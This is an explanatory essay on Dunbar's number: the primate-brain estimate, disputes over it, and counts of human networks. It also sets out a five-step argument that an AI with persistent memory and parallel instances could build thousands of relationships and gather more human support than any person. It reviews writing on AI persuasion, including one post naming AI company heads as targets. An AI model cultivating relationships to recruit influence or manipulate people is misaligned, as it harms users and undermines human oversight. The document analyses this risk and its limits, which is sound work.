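# Dunbar's number and whether AI can exceed the human limit on relationships

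## What Dunbar's number claims, and why AI reopens the question

Dunbar's number is the proposed limit of about 150 on the stable, personal relationships a person can maintain at once. The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar arrived at the figure in the early 1990s by extending to humans a pattern linking brain size to group size in other primates. In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (1993), Dunbar argued that the limit is cognitive and depends on the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. The claim is based on the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains to handle the demands of living in large, bonded groups.

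AI systems give a reason to reexamine the limit, because a company can run thousands of conversations at once from a single model and keep a record of what each user has told it. If human memory and the hours in a day limit a person to 150 relationships, such a system may be able to maintain many more. People also draw personal and political support from their relationships, so a system with thousands of them might gain a kind of influence that no single person has had. Several steps in this reasoning are doubtful, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

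### What counts as a relationship

Most people know far more than 150 others by name or by sight, which is consistent with Dunbar's claim. In *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, Dunbar (2025) counts a relationship among the 150 if it is mutual, has a history, and involves obligation, altruism, reciprocity and trust. Personal contact keeps it going. A fan who knows everything about a singer has no such relationship with her, because she does not know the fan. Relatives count, and in modern societies they make up about half of the total. In The Conversation, Dunbar responds to critics who say that platforms such as LinkedIn have made larger networks possible. He says the number covers relationships of some quality and excludes acquaintances.

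The people someone has relationships with form their personal network. It consists of nested circles of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, with the closest relationships in the smallest circle. Each circle includes the people in the smaller ones and is about three times the size of the one inside it. Dunbar also describes one or two intimates at the centre and, beyond the 150, wider circles of 500 acquaintances, 1,500 familiar faces and 5,000 faces that a person can recognise.

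People spend most of their social effort on a few close relationships. Dunbar (2020), in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, reports that about 40% goes to the closest five people and another 20% to the next ten. On average, that is about 8% for each of the five, 2% for each of the ten, and 0.3% for each of the remaining 135. Sociologists call close relationships with frequent contact strong ties and acquaintances with little contact weak ties. By these figures, many of the 150 relationships are already closer to weak ties.

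### Memory, attention and time

Suppose Maria meets Tom, a former colleague, for coffee every couple of months. Keeping up the friendship takes memory, time and attention. She has to remember that he changed jobs in the spring and no longer speaks to their old manager, whom she still sees. She has to set aside an hour and a half for each meeting. While Tom talks about his new flat, she has to notice that he hasn't mentioned his wife and decide whether to ask. Maria could reduce one of these demands without reducing the others. For example, a notebook would help her remember Tom's job, but she would still need the time to meet him.

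Keeping track of a group requires remembering who each person is and how each person relates to everyone else. The number of relationships grows faster than the group, since five people form 10 pairs and 150 people form 11,175. Gossip is one way to keep up with them. When Dunbar tallied conversations in a university refectory, about 38% of the content concerned the personal relationships of the speakers or third parties, and another 24% concerned personal experiences. He argued that language lets people learn how others behave without watching them.

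Dunbar writes that holding a group together is "not simply a memory problem", though people commonly take it for one. It also requires predicting what others will do, including how they will respond to one's own actions, and judging whether they will be reliable. He says that this demands more of the brain than recalling facts does, and that people who are better at inferring what others think and intend have more friends. Much of this effort is attention, the work of following one person's situation while dealing with them. In *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*, Burgess and Dunbar (2024) describe engaging with collaborators, or with technology, as requiring a continuous supply of "attentive work". Other researchers divide the demands of relationships differently. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (2025) lists time, memory capacity, cognitive ability and social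 motivation, since people differ in how much company they want.

Time is the easiest requirement of a relationship for researchers to measure. Each layer has a minimum rate of contact, which Dunbar puts at once a week for the closest 5, once a month for the 15 and once a year for the 150. When contact falls below the minimum, closeness declines measurably within a few months, although someone from the inner circles probably drops out of the 150 only after about three years of silence. When a phone call comes later than usual, it runs about 50% longer, seemingly because people sense that they have fallen behind. The minimum rates add up to roughly 515 contacts a year, which most people could manage, but a yearly message sustains only the weakest kind of tie.

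Roberts and Dunbar (2015), in *Managing Relationship Decay*, followed 25 school-leavers from one English city for 18 months and asked them at three points how close they felt to each of their relatives and friends, 1,291 people in all. Closeness to family rose slightly and closeness to friends fell. Of the 142 friends who began in the inner part of someone's network, only 69 were still there at the end. Participants who had made more new friends by the ninth month lost more closeness to their old ones over the next nine, as we would expect if their time for relationships were fixed. But the sample was small, and leaving school also changed much else in their lives, so the study can't rule out other explanations.

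Dunbar's older argument about time comes from grooming, the picking through fur by which monkeys and apes keep up their friendships. For 22 species of Old World monkeys and apes that live in stable groups, Dunbar fitted the line

G = −0.772 + 0.287 N

where N is the size of the group and G the percentage of the day that its members spend grooming. For a group of 147.8, his predicted figure for humans, the line gives about 42% of the day. The highest value that he found for any species was 18.9%, and he took about 20% to be the most that a primate can afford. The extrapolation is a long one, but the argument needs only its direction: upkeep by one-to-one contact becomes unaffordable as groups grow.

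Dunbar proposed that language evolved as a more efficient form of grooming. Someone who is grooming can do nothing else and can serve only one partner at a time, whereas people can talk while they work and address several listeners at once, about three by his estimate. In later work he adds laughter, singing, dancing, storytelling and shared meals as other ways of bonding. All of these reach more people by dividing one person's attention among them, a trade-off that matters for the comparison with AI.

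### From relationships to allies

Primates that groom each other form coalitions, which are sets of individuals who will act together for a shared end even at some disadvantage to themselves. Primate coalitions mostly protect their members from harassment by the rest of the group. Dunbar writes that coalition members' readiness to help each other is directly related to the time they spend grooming each other. In larger groups, where there is more harassment, individuals groom more, and they spend the extra time on a few key partners instead of spreading it over everyone. Dunbar sees something similar among farming peoples in New Guinea, whose clan-sized groupings supply the outer network of people a person can call on during a raid.

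If support depends on time spent together, a limit on relationships also limits how many allies one individual can keep through personal ties. Support may also affect how time is spent, since an animal has good reason to spend time with partners who have already proved reliable. 150 is a high estimate for the number of allies. Dunbar cites research on "sympathy groups" suggesting that a person can sustain very intense relationships with only 10 to 12 others, so the number who would take a serious risk for someone is probably closer to the second layer than to the fourth. Larger coalitions exist because rank, rules and shared identity can replace personal acquaintance, and the limit does not apply to those coalitions.

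### The argument about AI

The three constraints take a different form for an AI system. Persistent memory lets the system store information about a person and retrieve it in later conversations. A model can run as many instances, or copies, at once, all using the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, so a fact from last year affects a reply only if something brings it back into the window.

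Companies already sell products along these lines. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems built for ongoing relationships, with names, personalities and memories.

Parallel instances let an AI hold more conversations than one person has time for. Talking with each of 5,000 people for twenty minutes a week takes about 1,670 hours, and a week has only 168. Ten instances working around the clock could do it, or about 60 if everyone wants to talk during the same four hours of the evening. Each instance would talk to one person at a time, so nobody would have to share its attention. The remaining limit on the number of relationships is the money available for computing.

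The argument that such a system could become powerful through its relationships has five steps:

1. Personal ties help to win allies.
2. Memory, time and attention cap the number of ties that a human can keep up.
3. An AI with persistent memory and parallel instances does not face that cap.
4. Ties kept up at that scale still move people.
5. So an AI could assemble more support than any human.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each step. Observations of primates and the historical record of how leaders gained their followings bear on the link between ties and allies. Comparisons of primate brains and counts of personal networks test the human cap. Tests and simulations of AI systems, and observation of the systems people already use, can help test whether an AI escapes that cap. Experiments on influence by humans and by machines test whether ties at that scale still influence people. Nobody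 has observed an AI build a coalition from thousands of personal relationships, so the conclusion has to rest on the other four steps and on the historical record of what large coalitions require.

Two difficulties arise even without that evidence. An AI may have room for 5,000 people, but each of them has only the usual human allowance of hours and close ties, and the AI has to win a place within it. Roberts and Dunbar's study of school-leavers suggests that a newcomer gets that place partly at the expense of old friends.

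The other difficulty is that time spent with an AI may not mean what time spent with a person means. Dunbar says that close contact builds confidence that the other person will help out of obligation and commitment, beyond any favour owed. Tom learns something from Maria's afternoon with him because she had only one to give. An instance gives up nothing comparable, and a user who knows this may discount the attention. But people could also respond to being remembered and listened to whether or not the listener gives anything up. The definition of a relationship doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires reciprocity and it is unclear what an AI's side of that would be. For the argument about power, it would be enough that the human acts as if the tie were real.

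### Who has argued for it

Nobody seems to have published the five steps as a single argument, though parts of it are familiar from writing on AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities that could make an advanced AI powerful, and gives recruiting human support as one of its uses. This is close to the argument's conclusion, but Bostrom bases it on the AI's skill at modelling and persuading people, not on a limit on human relationships.

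Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considers systems well short of that level. One tool he imagines is a chatbot with millions of daily users, which its operators retrain to promote a conclusion of their choosing. He thinks scale helps such a tool mainly because it can learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which sort of person. The tool would have this advantage in data even if no user ever spoke to it twice. He expected progress to be gradual, defences to improve alongside it, and public reasoning to worsen moderately as a result.

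Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) comes closest to covering the whole chain of argument. Barnes finds no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. She gives an evolutionary reason not to expect any from brief contact, because people whom any untrusted stranger could talk into important actions would have fared badly. But she also writes that persuasion today is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time", and that friends and partners probably shape people's views much more, though good data are hard to get. Her essay therefore covers the value of personal ties and the part of the human limit that comes from time. If conversation time is the bottleneck, a machine that can supply much more of it could matter even if it argues no better than a person does. But the same reasoning counts against brief contact. Friends and partners are strong ties,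 and a system that gave each of a million people two minutes a month would be more like the untrusted stranger.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) makes a version of the third and fourth steps, predicting that increasingly humanlike AI systems may form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. Dunbar has mentioned machines only in passing when discussing the number itself. In *robin dunbar on key numbers and group dynamics*, an interview for the consultancy Roland Berger, he mentions two bot-detection algorithms that look for his layers in an account's connections. He says they work because bots are not human and would have networks that look completely different. His remark is about spotting bots, but it fits the third step because it assumes that software has no reason to reproduce the human pattern.

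*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for the time being. It still calls for more research on long-term influence from AI companions, which is where the relationship argument would apply. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, accepts that AI will persuade people but objects that it doesn't need to reach many of them. It names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. On that view, a few well-placed relationships would be enough. A human can maintain that many, so AI's advantage would have to come from handling each one better, and Dunbar's number would hardly matter.

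## The estimate from primate brains and the dispute over it

Dunbar extrapolated his figure of about 150 from other primates. Critics dispute his data, his choice of species, his statistical fit, and the idea that brains evolved to manage relationships. Their objections matter for the comparison with AI because his calculation is the original reason for thinking that people would reach a limit on relationships even with unlimited time.

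### How Dunbar calculated the number

The calculation uses the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres. That leaves 245.3 for everything else, so the ratio is about 4.1. For other primates, Dunbar used the average group sizes of 36 genera (sets of closely related species), including lemurs and their relatives as well as monkeys and apes. The line that fitted them best was

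log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log CR

where N is the average group size, CR is the neocortex ratio and the logarithms are to base 10. The line accounts for 76% of the variation in group size. For humans it gives

log N = 0.093 + (3.389 × log 4.1) = 0.093 + (3.389 × 0.61278) = 2.1697

N = 10^2.1697 = 147.8

Small differences in the ratio have large effects on the predicted group size, which grows with roughly the 3.4th power of the ratio. If the human ratio were 10% higher, the predicted group would be 38% larger.

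No other primate has a ratio near 4.1, so the human figure lies beyond the data. Dunbar puts the gap between humans and the next highest species at about 50%. His predicted group size of 62.5 for chimpanzees implies a ratio of about 3.2, which would make the gap nearer 30%, but the human estimate is an extrapolation either way. He acknowledged that statisticians frown on extrapolation but defended it by saying that his aim was exploratory. The 95% interval around his estimate runs from 100.2 to 231.1.

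Dunbar got different predictions from other measures of the brain. Neocortex size relative to body weight predicted groups of 107.6, an estimate of "extra" nerve cells predicted 189.1, and the absolute volume of the neocortex predicted 248.6. He preferred the neocortex ratio because it fitted the primate data best. That is a reasonable criterion, but the measure that best fits other primates may not give the best prediction for a species whose brain measurements fall outside their range. He then looked for human groups of about the predicted size and reported finding them in clans, villages and army companies.

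The estimate also depends on what counts as a group. Many prosimians, primates such as lemurs and bushbabies, look for food alone but sleep together. In *The functions of grooming and language*, a commentary published with Dunbar's 1993 article, Hauser, Gardner and colleagues recalculated the line using the size of prosimian sleeping groups. This reduced the predicted human group size to 71.5, about half of Dunbar's estimate, or to 58 without the logarithms.

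### Time, and what language added

The neocortex line gives the size of group that a brain could manage. Whether its owner has the time is a separate matter, and by Dunbar's grooming equation a group of 147.8 would have to spend about 42% of the day grooming, against the 20% or so that he thought any primate could afford. The uncertainty in the group size carries over, so the requirement could be anywhere from 28% to 66%. Turning the equation round gives the largest group that 20% of the day could hold together:

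N = (20 + 0.772) / 0.287 = 72

On these figures the human brain could handle about twice as many companions as grooming would leave time for.

Dunbar proposed that language filled the gap, and he estimated how much more efficient than grooming it had to be. Chimpanzee groups average 53.5 animals, so the predicted human group of 147.8 is 2.76 times as large. Since an animal can groom only one partner at a time, a speaker should be able to reach about 2.8 listeners, which makes a conversation of 3.8 people. He found groups of roughly that size in 3,070 bookings at a Massachusetts restaurant, which averaged 3.8 people, and in a university refectory, where conversations levelled off at about 3.4.

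The match is less impressive than it looks. The required gain falls to about 2.4 with the chimpanzee group size of 62.5 predicted by the neocortex line, and to about 2 with the limit of 72. The restaurant average comes from a distribution with two peaks, at tables for two and tables for four. Dunbar also says that people can talk comfortably at up to about 1.7 metres, and that a circle of that width has room for five. Acoustics alone could therefore explain why conversations stay small, regardless of why language evolved.

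According to Dunbar, talking let our ancestors bond in less time, which freed them from one limit on relationships but left the limit set by the brain. If he is right, technology that only saves people time should help them reach the brain's limit but not exceed it.

Hauser and colleagues doubted that talk could replace grooming so easily. Grooming takes time that an animal could have spent on something else, so it is good evidence that the groomer intends to invest in the relationship. Talk takes little effort, so it is harder to tell who is sincere. The same doubt applies to attention from an AI.

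### A reanalysis with much wider margins

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the brain calculation with more species and newer methods. They combined brain measurements from three sources and had neocortex volumes for 71 species. They also ran the calculation on whole-brain weight and skull capacity, for which they had larger samples.

Both of their methods allow for common ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar brains and live in similar groups partly because they inherited both from the same ancestor, so counting them as two independent pieces of evidence would overstate the strength of the evidence. One method, phylogenetic generalised least squares, fits a line while expecting related species to depart from it in similar ways. The other, a Bayesian model, treats ancestry as a source of variation between species and assigns a probability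 to each of a range of plausible group sizes.

| Used to predict group size | Species | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) | Least-squares estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex volume and volume of the rest of the brain, entered separately | 71 | 69.2 (3.8 to 292.0) | 16.4 (2.1 to 127.7) |
| Neocortex ratio | 71 | 108.6 (4.6 to 520.0) | 42.0 (5.2 to 336.3) |
| Brain weight and body weight | 142 | 79.8 (4.1 to 329.9) | 23.6 (3.2 to 175.6) |
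| Skull capacity and body weight | 126 | 79.1 (4.0 to 335.4) | 23.8 (3.2 to 177.8) |

Lindenfors and colleagues regard the Bayesian estimate of 69.2 as the best test of Dunbar's original claim. One of their supplementary analyses gave 134.0, close to his figure, but its interval ran from 7.0 to 583.2. With intervals this wide, no one can tell from the primate data whether the human group size is 20, 150 or 250.

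They also point out that the regression predicts a species' average group size, not the largest group its members can manage, so the top of the interval is a better estimate of the limit. In seven of the eight analyses above, the top is higher than 150. In 1993, Dunbar had defended using the average, arguing that primate groups grow until they split, so the largest groups on record are about to break up. Hauser and colleagues replied that this is true of only some primates. Howler monkey and gorilla groups change size as individuals come and go, so the maximum would be a better guide to their limit.

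The reanalysis is convincing about the number, but its wide intervals can't establish its further conclusion that humans have no hard cognitive limit on sociality. The intervals are as compatible with a limit of 150 as with no limit. In *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, Dunbar (2023) argues in his own defence that the intervals stop at 520, so even his critics' results place typical human groups in the tens or hundreds, not the thousands. He adds that his critics also found a relationship between brain size and group size.

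### Whether diet explains the pattern

Brain size and group size could be correlated without either affecting the other. Harcourt noted in another of the 1993 commentaries, *Brains, grouping and language*, that primates that live mainly on fruit have larger brains than leaf-eaters and also live in larger groups. Big patches of fruit are scattered and hard to find, which might favour a larger brain, and they can feed more animals at once. If so, the food supply would produce Dunbar's correlation even if managing relationships took no brainpower.

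DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) tested the social explanation in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They found that diet predicted the size of a species' brain, but measures of its social life did not. In the same year, Powell, Isler and Barton also reported evidence against the social explanation.

Dunbar and the biologist Susanne Shultz replied to these papers in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), where they argue that the critics confused a cause with a constraint. Suppose that predators forced some monkeys to live in larger groups, that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, and that only the species with enough fruit in their diet had enough energy to grow them. Diet would then predict brain size very well without being the reason brains grew. A regression that tests group size and diet as competing explanations of brain size can therefore be misleading,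 because both may be parts of one process.

To show how much the set-up of a regression matters, they took four variables from Powell and colleagues' data (brain size, body size, group size and the share of fruit in the diet) and ran four regressions, each explaining a different variable. Each gave a different picture of what affects what. They recommend path analysis instead, which estimates several links at once and compares many possible arrangements of causes. In their path analyses, group size is closely connected with the neocortex, whereas diet is connected mainly with the rest of the brain. In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) counts four published path analyses and says all of them support his view.

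That is a fair objection to how the critics set up their test, but path analysis doesn't establish whether brain size or group size drove the other's evolution either. It uses data from living species, and models with opposite causal directions can fit the same data equally well. Dunbar and Shultz's own diagram has an arrow from brain size to group size because brain size limits group size today. They infer that in the past, group size put evolutionary pressure on brain size. But they also report that when researchers tried to reconstruct the order of events, brain size and sociality in primates always appeared to change together, so the researchers couldn't tell which had changed first.

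Dunbar says that all but five of more than 50 published analyses find that brain size predicts group size. Lindenfors and colleagues point out that most of the replications used the same brain measurements, so the analyses are not 50 independent confirmations.

Dunbar himself observes that much of this argument doesn't bear on the human limit, because why brains grew is a separate question from whether they now restrict group size. Primates might have evolved big brains to find fruit and still be unable to manage groups too large for those brains to track. He is right, but this also means that winning the argument over diet would not support his estimate of 150.

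### The case for using apes alone

Dunbar and Shultz reply that Lindenfors and colleagues drew one line through species that belong on several. Plotted on a graph, primates seem to fall into four parallel bands, which Dunbar and Shultz call grades. Within each grade, group size rises steeply with brain size. A single line through all four is flatter than the line for any one grade, so it underestimates group size at the far right of the graph, where humans are. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data differs from the trend within each part.

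They also object to how the line was fitted. Ordinary least squares assumes that all the error is in one variable, here group size. Reduced major axis regression, which Dunbar used in 1993, also allows for error in the brain measurements and usually gives a steeper line. The predictions for humans from their own data depend heavily on these choices.

| Species on the line | Method | Predicted human group size |
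|---|---|---|
| All primates | Ordinary least squares | 82.4 |
| All primates | Reduced major axis | 139.0 |
| Hominoid grade | Ordinary least squares | 152.2 |
| Apes only | Ordinary least squares | 139.8 |

Dunbar and Shultz compare these figures with an average of 153.7 from counts of human networks and communities, and conclude that the hominoid line is correct. The apes-only line is safer to judge by, because "hominoid" ordinarily includes humans, and a line fitted partly to humans would not be an independent prediction about them.

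There is a good argument for giving the apes extra weight, because they are our closest relatives, but there are few species to study. Only about seven species of great ape and about 20 species of gibbon are alive today, and researchers have measured the neocortex in few of them. Another regression in the same article, based on the same collection of brain measurements, includes just 25 species of monkeys and apes combined. Dunbar and Shultz report that the apes-only line accounts for 95.8% of the variation in group size. That would be remarkable in a large sample, but it means much less in a tiny one. Three points with no real relationship between them will fit a line that well about one time in eight.

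Dunbar and Shultz found the grades by running a clustering program on the data, then measured how well a line fitted each cluster. Cutting a broad diagonal cloud of points into narrow diagonal strips will produce a tight fit within each strip, whether or not the strips correspond to anything in nature. Dunbar and Shultz reply that the same four grades appear in five sets of brain data, which helps, though the sets probably share many species. They also say that the other three grades, applied to the human brain, give group sizes close to the inner layers of a personal network. But a theory with four lines and a series of layers to match has many chances to succeed.

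Fitting a line to the apes alone also changes the method, since the figure of 147.8 came from all 36 genera. In the 1993 article, Dunbar wrote that chimpanzees were the only apes living in groups of the size that his equation predicted. A line fitted to the apes will suit them better, but its agreement with the old figure doesn't replicate the old result. The original method gives 139.0 in the table, which is reasonably close to 147.8. However, ordinary least squares minimises errors in the quantity it predicts, so there is a case for preferring it when the purpose is to predict group size.

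The disagreement over intervals is easier to resolve. A regression gives a narrow interval for the average of all species with a given brain ratio, and a wide interval for any one further species. For the ordinary line through all primates, Dunbar and Shultz calculate these as 55.0 to 120.2 and 26.0 to 251.2. They say that Lindenfors and colleagues should have reported the narrow interval, because the aim is to predict the average for humans and not the spread among individual people. But every point on the graph is already a species average, and the wide interval shows how far those averages scatter around the line. Humans are one more species, so the wide interval is the appropriate one. For the hominoid line, Dunbar and Shultz give a narrow interval of 70.8 to 195.0, so the appropriate range there must be wider than that.

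### Stress, fertility and other ways to hold a group together

Dunbar (2024) gives the brain a more limited role than his earlier work did. *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates* starts from the costs of living together. Group members drift apart during the day because they walk at different speeds and fill their stomachs at different rates. Crowding also causes stress, which can suppress the hormones that trigger ovulation in female mammals. In species with simple social arrangements, fertility falls so steeply as females are added to a group that at most about five females can live together.

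Many primates manage more than that, and Dunbar describes several ways they do it. Grooming releases endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, which help two animals bond. Chains of friends link small coalitions of grooming partners into a larger group. Demanding mental skills, including self-control and working out what others intend, let an animal handle many weak ties. He reports that fertility peaks at group sizes of about 15, 35, 50 and 135 in different sets of species, and suggests that each step up required some new solution. On this account, the limit comes from stress and reproduction, and a big brain raises it.

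*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the article in November 2025. The objection that bears most directly on Dunbar's number comes from Kaufmann, Brooks and colleagues (2025), who argue in *What Holds Groups Together* that Dunbar concentrates on bonds between pairs and overlooks interdependence and joint commitment. Animals that raise young together, or face a common enemy, have reasons to stay together that don't depend on each pair being friends. If Kaufmann and colleagues are right, a group can grow well beyond the number of personal relationships that any member maintains, so its size is a poor measure of that number.

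Lee and Strier (2025) object that Dunbar's focus on primates with stable groups leaves out much of the variation in how primates live. Dunbar also holds that human social life depends on understanding several levels of thoughts about other people's thoughts, as when Maria suspects that Tom thinks his wife wants him to leave his job. *What makes social abilities sophisticated* (2025), a commentary, calls the evidence for ever-higher levels of this reasoning weak. If it is, one of the proposed links between a larger brain and a larger network is also weak.

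Dunbar's response, *Unpacking social complexity* (2025), sets out to correct what he considers major misunderstandings, mainly of the social brain hypothesis. He hasn't retreated from the hypothesis, and brain size still features in his articles on friendship since 2023. *Dunbar's number*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, had claimed that brain size had all but disappeared from his writing on friendship and that time and bonding had taken its place. But the post also argues that many people may run out of time before they reach the limit their brains allow, and that point still stands.

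### Brain scans and a simulation

Brain-imaging studies can compare people with one another, which avoids extrapolating from other species to humans. Dunbar counts more than 20 imaging studies of humans, and three of monkeys, in which particular parts of the brain were larger in individuals with larger social networks. Several of these parts are in the neocortex, including areas of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, that people use to work out what others think, but others, such as the amygdala and the cerebellum, are outside it. The imaging results suggest that Hauser and colleagues were right to ask in 1993 why anyone should look at the whole neocortex when the prefrontal cortex, or the hippocampus with its role in long-term memory, might matter more.

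These correlations fit the idea that social life makes demands on the brain, but they don't show that the brain limits how many relationships a person can have. A larger prefrontal cortex might help a person keep up more friendships, or years of keeping up friendships might have enlarged it. Dunbar and Shultz themselves cite a well-known study of London taxi drivers when they remark that genes probably determine brain structure much less than people often assume. Age and personality could also affect both the brain and the network. Even proof that the brain affects network size wouldn't establish a limit, because a tendency for people with more brain tissue to have more friends doesn't show the maximum number anyone can have.

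A simulation can isolate a cause in a way that brain scans can't. In *Processing power limits social group size* (2013), Dávid-Barrett and Dunbar simulated individuals that had to coordinate with each other, and varied the kinds of information those individuals could process. Larger groups could coordinate only when their members handled more complex information, and the extra processing was a disadvantage where small groups were best. The model shows that a limit of the kind Dunbar proposes is possible, and that greater processing power could raise it. It describes primates only if their groups face the same coordination problem, and its units of processing can't be converted into human brain volume or a number of friends.

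This model is easier to apply to an AI system than the primate regression is, because an AI system has no neocortex ratio. If the computation needed for coordination limits the number of relationships, more computation should allow more of them. The model does not predict whether people would value a relationship with such a system.

### From group size to personal relationships

Every version of the primate regression predicts the size of a group, but Dunbar's number is about an individual's relationships. These can differ, since an animal in a group of 50 may groom only a few of the others. Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, concluded that the mental overload arises within these small grooming cliques rather than from the total number of pairs in the group. Larger groups form when several cliques join. Hauser and colleagues likewise saw no evidence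 that primates groom more partners as their groups grow. The brain's most direct limit may therefore be closer to the inner layers of a human network than to the outer one.

Recognizing someone takes much less than having a relationship with them, and the primate evidence suggests a higher limit for it. Harcourt describes a test in which a researcher named Mori threw a peanut between two macaques and watched whether each went for it. In groups of fewer than 300, the monkeys acted with confidence, as if they knew who the other was and which of them would win a fight. In larger groups they hesitated. Harcourt concedes that this is a relatively simple kind of knowledge, but he counts the existence of fairly stable groups of several hundred macaques as strong evidence against Dunbar's hypothesis, because 300 is well above the maximum Dunbar proposed for any primate. The peanut test at least suggests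 that recognition and knowledge of rank can extend further than friendship. Dunbar accepts this for humans, placing acquaintances and familiar faces outside the 150.

Some species also fall a long way from the line. Black and white colobus monkeys have relatively small brains and can live in groups of up to 200, while orangutans have relatively large brains and live mostly alone. Habitat, food and predators explain much of how a species lives, and brain size can at most set a limit that many animals never approach. Finding that limit would require putting individuals under pressure to keep more relationships than they normally do and seeing when they failed, because an average from groups in the wild doesn't reveal it.

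Comparisons between species can therefore support the claim that group living and large brains are connected in primates, and they make a cognitive limit in humans plausible. They don't establish that the limit is 150, and they can't show how much it varies between people. They also can't show how far a person could exceed it with a diary, a telephone or software that keeps records of people they know, because no other primate has any of these.

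## Counts of the relationships people keep

Researchers can count people's actual relationships instead of extrapolating from other primates, but they must first decide whom to include, and their criteria have differed widely. *When Networks Speak Volumes* (Lubbers, Molina and Valenzuela, 2019) reviewed earlier estimates of how many people someone knows on average, which ran from fewer than 100 into the thousands, with Dunbar's 150 near the low end.

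### The studies behind the average of 153.6

In his 2020 review, Dunbar lists eleven estimates of the size of personal networks. They average 153.6, close to the 147.8 he had predicted from primate brains.

| What the researchers counted | Sample | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Ties in small-world experiments | 2 experiments | 134 |
| People on Christmas-card lists | 43 | 153.5 |
| Women's personal networks | 251 | 71.8 |
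| Personal networks | 339 | 174.9 |
| Mobile phone contacts, Europe | 26,680 | 134.3 |
| Mobile phone contacts, China | 15,209 | 141.4 |
| Guests at US weddings | Ten-year average | 143.7 |
| E-mail contacts | 35,600 | 250 |
| Facebook friends | 1,000,000 | 150 to 250 (most common size) |
| Facebook friends, UK | 3,375 | 169 |
| Scientific co-authors | 285,577 | 116.8 |

Dunbar's figure is the unweighted average of these eleven rows, with the Facebook range entered as 200, so the 43 Christmas-card lists count as much as the 285,577 scientists. The standard deviation he reports, 46.0, measures variation among the studies rather than among individual people.

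The rows also differ in what they count as a relationship. The Christmas-card count includes everyone in the households that received a card, so one colleague with a husband and three children adds five people. A wedding guest list usually combines the families and friends of two people, and its length depends partly on what they can afford. Scientists can share a paper with people they have never met. Even the two surveys of whole personal networks gave very different averages, 71.8 and 174.9. The overall average might be close to 150 because that number is a real feature of social life, or because some of these methods count too many people and others too few.

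The same table lists communities, such as medieval villages, Hutterite farms and companies of soldiers, whose average size is 158.0. These sizes are weaker evidence about individuals, because a villager might have ignored half the village and had close relatives in the next one. The entry for church congregations is an ideal size rather than a measured one.

Dunbar's average also leaves out some low counts from elsewhere in his review. Two studies of Facebook messages found average networks of 40.9 and 27.0 people. Adding these two figures to the eleven rows would lower the average to about 135.

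### Calls, posts and replies

Phone companies and social media platforms hold records of contact for millions of people, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. They still have to choose whose records to use. MacCarron, Kaski and Dunbar (2016), in *Calling Dunbar's Numbers*, started with the calls that about 6 million customers of a European phone company made in 2007. To exclude casual and business calls, they counted two people as connected only if each had called the other. They then kept only the 26,680 customers with at least 100 contacts, fewer than one in 200 of the original customers.

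MacCarron and colleagues excluded customers with fewer than 100 contacts because many people use a phone only for emergencies or to arrange meetings, so their calls show only a small part of their network. But they chose 100 because earlier research had put the natural range at about 100 to 250, and a sample selected this way can't have an average below 100. The average was 129.9. Another 301,190 customers had between 50 and 100 contacts, with averages of about 64 in the two largest subgroups. Including them would lower the overall average to roughly 70. The 134.3 in Dunbar's table comes from an even smaller group, the 5,983 customers whose contacts a computer program sorted into five clusters.

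The phone records are more useful as a test of the layers. The program ordered each customer's contacts by number of calls and divided them at natural breaks. It most often found four clusters, which gave layers of 4.1, 11.0, 29.8 and 128.9 people. The inner layers are a little smaller than Dunbar's but grow at a similar rate. Other programs split the same records into two or three clusters, and the middle layers varied a lot in size. The outermost layer always contains everyone the customer called, so its size depends on how many contacts the selected customers had and isn't evidence that relationships change in character at about 150.

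The number of relationships people have on Facebook depends on whether researchers count listed friends or people who exchange messages. In *The Structure of Online Social Networks Mirror Those in the Offline World* (2015), Dunbar, Arnaboldi and colleagues took two samples of active users and counted only relationships with more than one message a year. Users in the two samples averaged 40.9 and 27.0 such relationships. Facebook allows 5,000 friends, but most of these users communicated with fewer than 100 people. Their networks had inner layers of about the expected sizes, but the layer of 150 was missing. Dunbar and colleagues note that Facebook was still new in 2009, when the later sample was downloaded, and that private profiles hid some of the weaker ties. Both explanations are plausible, but they also mean that the data can't confirm the outer limit.

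The best-known result from social media comes from *Validation of Dunbar's number in Twitter conversations*, in which Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011) examined 25 million conversations among 1.7 million users. They ignored lists of followers, counted a user as having a tie to another only after replying to them, and measured the tie's strength by the number of replies. The average number of replies a user sent to each contact rose with the number of contacts, peaked at between 100 and 200 contacts, and then fell. They concluded that users can maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships.

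The peak doesn't establish a maximum number of relationships. Suppose Maria has sent 1,000 replies to 150 people, an average of 6.7 each. If she then replies once to each of another 150 people, her average falls to 3.8, although she has neglected none of the first 150. The records also covered almost four years, so some of a user's contacts may have lapsed before others began. A more informative measure is the number of ties with replies in both directions, which levelled off at 200 to 300 as more people replied to a user. This suggests that users' capacity to respond is limited, but at a somewhat higher number than the peak.

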